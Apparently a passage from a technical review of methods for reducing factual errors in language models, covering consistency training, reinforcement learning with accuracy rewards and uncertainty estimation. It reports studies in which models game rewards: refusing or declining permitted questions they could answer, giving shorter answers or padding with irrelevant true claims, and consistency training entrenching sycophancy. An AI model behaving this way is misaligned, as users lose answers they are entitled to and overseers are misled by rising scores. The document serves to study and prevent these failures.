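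5. Fine-tune the model on the statements judged true.

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the claim that the Sahara is the world's largest desert. This claim implies that the Sahara is larger than the Antarctic desert, to which the model gives only 20%, and contradicts the claim that the largest desert is in Antarctica, to which it gives 90%. If the first claim is true, the second must be true and the third false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first two claims are false and the third is true, the probability is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. Because the second combination is more probable, the procedure rejects the misconception about the Sahara, which the model would have accepted on its own.

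Coherence can correct the false belief in this case because the model had also learned related facts that conflict with it. If the model had been equally wrong about Antarctica, the procedure would have confirmed the error and trained the model on claims that follow from it. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the version that starts from the model's own statements improved accuracy by 12%.

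### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels a whole set of claims as true or false without any correct labels to learn from. It looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of conflicts

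The first term is high if the model can easily predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model has learned. The second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true. Without it, labelling every claim true could score well, because identical labels are easy to predict.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

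1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks an example and asks the model for the likeliest label, given the examples already labelled.
3. If the new label creates a conflict, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and becomes stricter as the search goes on.

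Wen and colleagues labelled 2,560 answers to TruthfulQA's questions in this way, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 70B on the labels, and tested it on 1,000 other answers. It judged 90.9% of them correctly, up from about 60% before training. Training on the correct labels gave 92.0%, and training on labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9%. The researchers found their result suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment with the correct labels deleted from the data file, and one researcher replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

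The 90.9% is for judging answers that someone else wrote, so it doesn't show how often the model would answer truthfully itself. Some of the gain may also have come from the wording of TruthfulQA's options, which often gives away the right one. Labels based on those clues would also predict one another well. Wen and colleagues respond to the related worry that the model had seen the test in pretraining. They say that it did little better than chance before they trained it, and that they had changed the format of the questions.

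They also compared their labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The model did better with their labels, probably because these fit its understanding of the task. That is useful for training, but it also suggests that the remaining errors follow the model's own misunderstandings, so more checks of its coherence are unlikely to find them.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the text. They built pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. They also conclude that people still need to check whether a model has interpreted a task as they intended.

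### Agreement between steps of reasoning

In July 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to single steps of reasoning in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve 2,500 problems. When its answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, turned the fact into a separate question. In 23% of all cases, Qwen3 got the fact wrong while reasoning but right when asked separately. It lacked the fact in only 4% of cases. In another 7%, the error was a conflict with the context.

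These are good conditions for consistency training, because the model usually has the right fact and needs only to use it. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program scores each final answer.
2. The model compares every step of a solution with each of the other seven solutions. A step gets +1 if the other solution supports it, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise.
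3. A weighted sum gives the step's consistency score. Solutions with a right final answer have a weight of 0.8, and the others 0.2.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes each solution as usual, but adjusts the effect on each step by up to 20% in favour of the more consistent ones.

The method needs correct final answers as outside labels. It uses agreement only to help decide which steps deserve credit or blame.

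After training, the share of facts that Qwen3 got wrong only while reasoning fell from 23% to 17%, while the share it did not know hardly changed (3.8% before, 3.2% after). This fits a method that helps a model use its knowledge without adding to it. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 45.9% to 55.3%, but reinforcement learning without the consistency scores reached 54.5%. Across three models and three tests of factual errors, the scores added between 0.6 and 2.6 points. They also made training more than 40% slower. GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as a reference, disagreed with about a quarter of the contradictions the models reported, so better judgements might produce larger gains.

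### When agreement is evidence of truth

All these methods assume that a model's errors are spread over different wrong answers rather than concentrated on one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers. Two independent samples agree on the right answer 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and on a wrong one 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right 16 times out of 22, or 73% of the time. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong answer, the samples agree on it 36% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

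Mathematics is closer to the favourable case, because mistakes can lead to many different wrong answers, while different methods can reach the right one. Prasad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between vote share and accuracy in their experiments. Wrong answers about obscure facts, such as birthdays, can also vary widely, but then no answer gets much support, and the most common one is likely to be wrong too. Agreement helps most with facts that the model can recall some of the time.

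Training a model to agree with itself works poorly on popular misconceptions. The model has read the same error many times in similar words, so its samples share the error, just as people come to share it through repetition. Paraphrasing the question doesn't help if every version produces the same wrong answer.

A method that looks for coherence could also find what a persona believes instead of what is true. The statements that a flat-earther would accept, for example, are consistent with one another and easy to predict. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested an earlier method that searched a model's activations for a pattern separating contradictory statements. They showed that it could end up sorting the statements by whether they matched the opinion of a character in the prompt.

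The same can happen with any feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, using data less tidy than the usual benchmarks. Their results fall under three headings.

**Other prominent features.** They took pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems and added a note to one solution in each pair, chosen at random, saying that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They also tested the methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted them mainly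 by political leaning.

**Unbalanced data.** Another test was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them did poorly. A classifier trained on an easier, labelled task did much better with the 70-billion-parameter model (a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not with the 8-billion one (0.67). On maths problems, however, some methods did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong.

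**Questions without an answer.** In a test that mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, the methods assigned roughly the same confidence to both. A method that labels every statement as true or false will also label value judgements, and fine-tuning would then teach the model those labels as facts.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining several classifiers and adding some easy labelled examples. Each helped in some cases, but neither solved the problems reliably. In place of internal coherence maximization, they tested a substitute that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. The two procedures had produced labels of similar accuracy in previous work. Because they used this substitute and didn't fine-tune any models, their results are indirect evidence against Wen's method. The results do show that a good score on TruthfulQA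 is weak evidence of how well such methods will do on political claims.

### Agreeing with the user

If a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and the model confirms it, the model makes a factual error because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Consistency training seems like a natural way to prevent this. Bias-augmented consistency training, for example, records the answer a model gives to a neutral prompt, then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading hint. Activation consistency training does the same with the model's internal activations.

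Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training can make sycophancy worse. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the user had correctly worked out a greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. This also taught the models to confirm wrong results. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, and sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Bias-augmented training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 10 points, and activation training by 19.

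Their explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. These models agreed with users in much the same words every time. Another fault, cheating on the tests used to score them, took many forms, and activation training cut it by 55 points. A control experiment suggests that choosing among answers is part of the problem. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on one answer of their own to each prompt, without selection or revision, but it rose by 7.8 points when they trained on answers they had revised themselves.

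Developers of both kinds of training had reported that it reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different results to the starting model. The earlier work used ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, so the training spread good behaviour. Their own results support this explanation, since sycophancy rose by about 20 points in base Llama models but didn't change on average in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Consistency training is therefore less likely to increase sycophancy if a developer starts with a normal assistant than if they apply it before other post-training.

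Even when the training works, it doesn't teach a model which hints to trust. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) compares four kinds of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint such as "I believe the answer is B", but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring every hint.

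The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came at the start of the prompt. After activation training, Llama 3.1 8B followed wrong hints 82% less often when they came before the answer options, but only 17% less often when they came after. One model looked more resistant to wrong hints than it was because it had come to favour the letter D, which it chose for 54% of questions without a hint.

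Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, and they don't argue for perfectly consistent models. They recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training for helpfulness and limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They also expect consistent models to be easier to audit. This is plausible if the auditor knows the right answers, since a stable error is easier to reproduce than an occasional one. But an auditor who relies on contradictions to find errors will find fewer errors.

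### Finding errors that have become consistent

A developer can't detect this failure by measuring consistency, because consistency rises whether the model settles on true answers or false ones. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions in four wordings each, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four wordings | 450 | 620 |
| The same wrong answer in all four | 150 | 300 |
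| Answers vary | 400 | 80 |

The share of questions with consistent answers has risen from 60% to 92%, but accuracy has risen only from 65% to 66%, assuming the varying answers are right half the time. Consistent answers have also become less trustworthy, since 75% were right before training and only 67% are right now. The number of questions that get the same wrong answer every time has doubled.

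The following checks can expose such a change. All but the last two need some correct answers, but a few hundred are often enough.

1. Before training, check a sample of the labels against an outside source, and group them by how strongly the model's answers agreed. If labels with near-unanimous agreement are often wrong, a stricter threshold won't help.
2. Fill in the table above for several kinds of question, including popular misconceptions and obscure facts. Maths problems alone will make the method look better than it is.
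3. Measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions during training. Stop if the majority answer's share of the votes keeps rising while accuracy stays level or falls.
4. Test hints that are right as well as hints that are wrong, and put them in different parts of the prompt.
5. Train a second copy on single answers that the model wrote itself, without selecting for agreement. If it improves as much, agreement wasn't the cause.
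6. Look for other features that could explain the labels, such as length, political leaning or the user's opinion. Add one of these features at random to half the examples and see whether the labels change.
7. Give the same questions to a model from another family and look up the answers on which the two disagree. Different models share only some of their consistent errors, so this finds some mistakes that no amount of resampling would reveal.

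## Reinforcement learning with rewards for factual accuracy

DPO trains a model on a fixed collection of answers. Reinforcement learning uses new answers that the model writes throughout training, so the model learns from its current errors instead of those it made at the start. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B using CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. The original model answered 43.5% of the questions wrongly, and DPO barely changed that figure (43.7%). Repeating DPO with new pairs of answers lowered it to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 19.4%.

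The drawback of rewarding factual accuracy is that it can teach a model to say less or decline to answer, since these are often the easiest ways to earn the reward.

### When answering pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns a points and a wrong answer loses k points. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for giving it is:

q − k(1 − q) = (1 + k)q − k

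Answering pays if this is more than a, which means:

q > (k + a) / (k + 1)

| Right | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The top row is the usual reward for training on maths and code. It encourages guessing in the same way as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

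The model never has to state a probability. During training, it answers some questions and declines others, and each update makes the choice that received more reward more likely. After training, it either answers or says "I don't know".

### Three reward levels

TruthRL uses the rewards in the third row, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A larger Llama model classifies each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replies with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely.

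Suppose a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers. If every reply that isn't right gets −1, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With three levels, the abstention gets 0 and the average is −0.75. The abstention is then 0.75 above the average and the wrong answers are 0.25 below it, so the model will decline such questions more often. If the group instead contains one abstention and three right answers, which get +1 each, the average is 0.75 and the abstention is 0.75 below it, so the same reward discourages abstaining on questions the model can answer.

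The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. "Two levels" means 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Training | Right, closed-book | Wrong, closed-book | Declined, closed-book | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Declined, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45% | 15% | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29% | 71% | 0% | 51% | 49% | 0% |
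| Two levels | 43% | 57% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Three levels | 39% | 16% | 45% | 57% | 19% | 24% |

The main result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from the test with documents, where the model also gave more right answers. In the closed-book test, wrong answers fell even further, but right answers also fell slightly, so the improvement came from abstaining. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers. Across four closed-book tests, its right answers fell from 23% to 19% of questions, while its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%.

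Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two values fixed.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best net score. This is unsurprising, since the net score has the same 50% threshold as that reward. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 3 and the one trained with 0 would score −2. *TIAR* (2026) makes the related criticism that the three-level reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and instead adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how often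 the model's attempts succeed.

### When the penalty fails to set the threshold

GRPO can remove the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the rewards are 0, −k, −k and −k. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43k, so the abstention gets 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether k is 1 or 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most groups contain only one or two different rewards, so the penalty's size rarely affects training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that once a model rarely answers, the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50% whatever the penalty, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set it at 82%.

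He and colleagues subtract the average but skip the division. They also let the user set the threshold by stating a target accuracy in the prompt, and scale the rewards down when the target is high so large penalties don't dominate training. Raising the target from 10% to 90% made Qwen3-4B decline 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The target affects the model's behavior, but the model doesn't reliably meet it. This still improves on the results in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which found that penalties stated in a prompt had little effect on leading models, and that a separate model for each penalty worked better than one model for all.

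A large penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. If the penalty k for a wrong answer is 3 and a model is right 40% of the time, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4, while refusing everything earns 0. Che and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that training can gradually lead a model to refuse everything, including questions where its chance of being right is well above the threshold. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like an improvement.

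Developers usually rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent such extremes, but here it fails. If A is the chance of answering, the pulls of the reward and the drift penalty are both proportional to A(1 − A). This is 0.25 when A is 50% but about 0.01 when A is 1%, so a model that rarely answers gets almost no push to answer more often. Within ten training steps of one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

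The proof relies on conditions that an ordinary transformer may not meet, and TruthRL's main runs didn't collapse. However, one variant did collapse when Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed matching rule. The model declined 96% of questions and got none right, probably because such a rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

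Penalties for wrong answers can also interfere with learning to solve problems. Suppose a model solves a type of maths problem 40% of the time and would reach 80% with practice. With a penalty of 3, it earns more reward by declining to answer, so it gets no practice. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) found that penalties led to fewer right answers and longer attempts than a plain reward of 1 or 0. It argues for training a model to solve problems separately from training it to decide when to abstain.

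### Scoring a long answer

A biography can't simply be right or wrong, so the reward has to combine many claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, nevertheless use a reward with only two values:

1. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt.
2. When the model writes an answer, the program retrieves the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
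3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if it finds none, and 0 if it finds any.

Checking the whole answer at once is two to four times as fast as checking each claim. An answer also doesn't lose its reward just because it includes something the passages don't mention.

For short questions, an abstention gets the same reward as a right answer. The formula gives a threshold of 100%, so a model could maximize the reward alone by declining every question. The drift penalty prevents this. With it, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities of right answers and abstentions grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the starting model is right 20% of the time on a question,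 declines 5% of the time and is wrong 75% of the time, the ideal result is 80% right and 20% declined.

Real training moves models toward this ideal but falls well short of it. On PopQA, a test of facts that includes many obscure ones, training cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71% to 27% of questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When prompted to guess, the model was right 20.2% of the time before training and 20.6% after, so its knowledge had not changed much.

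The more common design gives partial credit. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, split each answer into claims, check them with web search and calculate:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The reward's three terms measure accuracy, detail and relevance, and λ and μ weight the last two. Adding 1 to T makes the accuracy term favour some detail too. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with nine earns 0.9.

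The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training with each version of the reward, averaged over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
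| Accuracy, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail together produced the worst answers, even though their factual scores were the highest. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then listed true facts about immigration law. Adding a relevance term to the reward prevents this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model without the detail term, and their reported gain of 23.1 points comes from that model.

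### All or nothing, or partial credit

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit encourages adding true but irrelevant or trivial statements, while an all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for this padding. When they trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, the share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 62% to 37.5% with all-or-nothing and to 41% with partial credit. The rewards differed more in their effect on general quality, as the model's score on AlpacaEval's general instructions fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with all-or-nothing and to 42.2 with partial credit.

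This comparison is limited because the partial-credit reward appears to have been the factual score alone, without the relevance term that prevents padding. Quality also suffered when the researchers used a two-valued reward that gave 1 to any answer with at least half its claims supported and 0 to the rest. They attribute maintaining quality to combining a two-valued reward with a judgement of the whole answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found little difference between requiring every claim to be supported and rewarding the share of supported claims, though rewarding the share did slightly better when they counted individual claims.

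### Answers that say less

Models can also exploit an all-or-nothing reward, in this case by making fewer claims. The table shows the number of claims per answer before and after training. Some figures are the published number of claims multiplied by the share that were supported.

| Study, model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
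| Wang and colleagues (2025), Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), Qwen3-4B, answers based on a document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

When a model is mostly wrong, training it to say less removes few true claims. In the biographies, nearly all the claims that training removed were unsupported. On LongFact, 90% of Qwen3-4B's claims were already right, and training removed about six true claims along with two false ones. A developer should therefore measure detail on subjects where the model is already accurate, because more true claims can be lost there.

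The same figures can include refusals. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a fully correct long answer because it contains no false claims. By that measure, the share of correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but people who read the replies found that the model had refused about 30% of the requests.

Wang and colleagues deducted up to 0.2 points from answers with little information, but the answers still became shorter. They also tried two alternatives to this deduction. The first gave a bonus for having as many claims as the original model's answer, which raised the number of claims again but produced the lowest accuracy of the three rewards. The second gave a bonus if a judge rated the answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down longer answers for their errors.

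The same group tried a more specific remedy the following year. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give each question a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one, and a third model merges them. Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, and optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. Their preferred reward is:

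reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W

G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise, C is the rubric score, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
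| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Support, number of claims, preference | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, rubric, preference | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |
| Rubric only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |

Rewarding answers only for being supported made them less detailed and halved the win rate in creative writing, which wasn't part of the training. The preferred reward improved every measure, but the share of fully supported answers rose by only six percentage points, partly because the answers were longer. The method worked better with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where that share rose from 21% to 38% and coverage rose from 36% to 46%.

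In closed-book biographies, the share of fully supported answers stayed close to zero with every reward. A checklist tells the model what to cover but doesn't supply the facts. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to training models to say "I don't know", which they argue conceals missing knowledge. They instead continue pretraining on the facts while using DPO to make common wrong answers less likely. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA from 16% to 49%, compared with 39% for continued pretraining alone. However, the method only adds chosen facts and doesn't help with those missing from the training data.

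### Probes in place of a judge

Checking claims by web search is slow and expensive. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, published by an interpretability company in 2026, describes a cheaper reward based on probes that read a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 with web search labelled claims written by Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Goodfire trained probes to predict those labels. Training then worked as follows:

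1. One probe finds specific claims in the model's answer, and another predicts whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model writes several possible corrections or retractions.
3. Two further probes score these, and the scores become the reward.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its score by changing its own activations. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

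Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but only when the probes run while the model is in use and pick the best of 32 corrections for each doubtful claim. About 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows, and 12.5 from the corrections themselves. With probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations.

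A probe that predicts whether a claim is false while the model is in use explicitly estimates uncertainty, so most of the 58% comes from a different family of methods. The training alone achieved much less than TruthRL or the all-or-nothing reward did on their own tests.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve maths and programming, usually with the plain reward of 1 or 0. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the side effects on four small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before this training and 8% afterwards. One problem left out how many numbers were on a blackboard, and a trained model assumed there were 18 and gave an answer.

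To fix this, they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini created them by removing a necessary fact from ordinary problems or making it vague. In a checked sample, 87% had no answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable test problems. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems, but didn't change on another test.

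The model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, though it was trained only on maths. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. They didn't test it on factual questions that do have answers, so it may have become too ready to decline factual questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) guards against this by deducting points for declining a solvable problem. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and gets full credit only if it also correctly explains what is missing.

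Reasoning models also made more factual errors in long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. For QwQ-32B the figure was 38%, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only maths and code. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a before-and-after test. The result doesn't contradict Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps a model recall facts, because a model can recall more facts and still guess more often when recall fails.

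If errors start in the reasoning, rewarding accurate steps might prevent them. FSPO, a 2025 method that Hu and colleagues describe, adds rewards for factual accuracy at each step. Other tests of the idea have been disappointing. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a score for the quality of the reasoning to TruthRL. The best raised the reasoning score from 56.6% to 59.1%, but none improved the net score. When Wang and colleagues (2025) checked every claim in the reasoning, answers based on a document improved, but those on LongFact got worse. The checker may have penalized tentative ideas that the model later rejected. The team settled on having the model summarize its reasoning and checking only the summary.

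### Choices for a developer

A judge that rejects correct answers is especially harmful, as the collapse of TruthRL's matching-rule variant shows, so it is worth measuring how often the judge rejects answers that people accept. A lenient judge is also a problem. Wang and colleagues (2025) got worse results with a Gemini Flash model as the judge than with the stricter GPT-OSS-120B. Speed matters too, because the judge has to score every answer during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the judge's steps in parallel. They used different models to evaluate the results, but nobody checked the answers by hand.

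For short answers, the seriousness of an error determines the penalty for it. The developer should then check which questions the trained model declines to answer, since its actual threshold for answering may differ from the intended one. For long answers, rewarding relevance or using a rubric is safer than rewarding the number of claims.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect, while making 50% unanswerable lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. Their smallest model learned to decline only when the share reached 30%, so the right share varies by model. Questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time also help, because they give it both right and wrong answers to compare. Wang and colleagues (2025) built their closed-book long questions from ones that the model got right in some, but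 not all, of eight attempts.

The prompts also matter. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues included permission to say "I don't know" in half the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. Developers who train a model this way should keep that permission in the finished product's system prompt, or test the model carefully without it.

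In Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, a drift penalty weight (β) of 0.001 let the model earn its reward with very short answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right value depends on the model and the scale of the reward, so it is better to try several and compare how detailed the answers are.

**When to stop training.** Models learn to decline faster than they learn to answer correctly. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, one of Wang and colleagues' models sharply reduced its wrong answers in the first 40 steps, but its accuracy rose substantially only after that. Stopping at step 40 would have made the model more cautious but missed most of the gain in right answers. Training for too long can damage other skills, so Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The average reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because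 it also rises when a model gives up answering. Tracking the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and the number of supported claims, shows whether that is happening.

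## Comparison with methods that estimate uncertainty

The main alternative to these methods is to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that an application can withhold doubtful answers, word them cautiously or mark them for checking. An estimate doesn't correct wrong answers by itself. If a model gives the wrong birthplace, a user can learn from a good estimate that the answer is doubtful, but not which town is right.

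### How the estimates work

The estimate that takes the least computation is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. It needs none beyond generating the answer, but a developer needs access to the model's token probabilities. A low value can also be misleading, because the model may give an answer a high total probability but divide it among several wordings.

Semantic entropy solves the wording problem by comparing meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested it widely in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability of each group and calculates:

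semantic entropy = −( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

Here p₁ is the probability of the first group, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. It is 0.33 if one meaning has 90% of the probability and another has 10%, and 1.61 if five meanings have 20% each. The method needs several samples per question. A low value shows only that the answers agree.

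A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. *I-CALM* (2026) combines this method with a prompt that sets out the payoffs for answering and abstaining, without changing the model's weights.

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated estimate can still be useless for finding errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

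A filter needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the published results that Yona and colleagues collected, most values for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

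They then simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75% of questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers, which left about 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95, which is higher than that of any method they found for questions that depend on knowledge. The exact losses depend on the simulated confidence scores, and they would be smaller with a less strict target.

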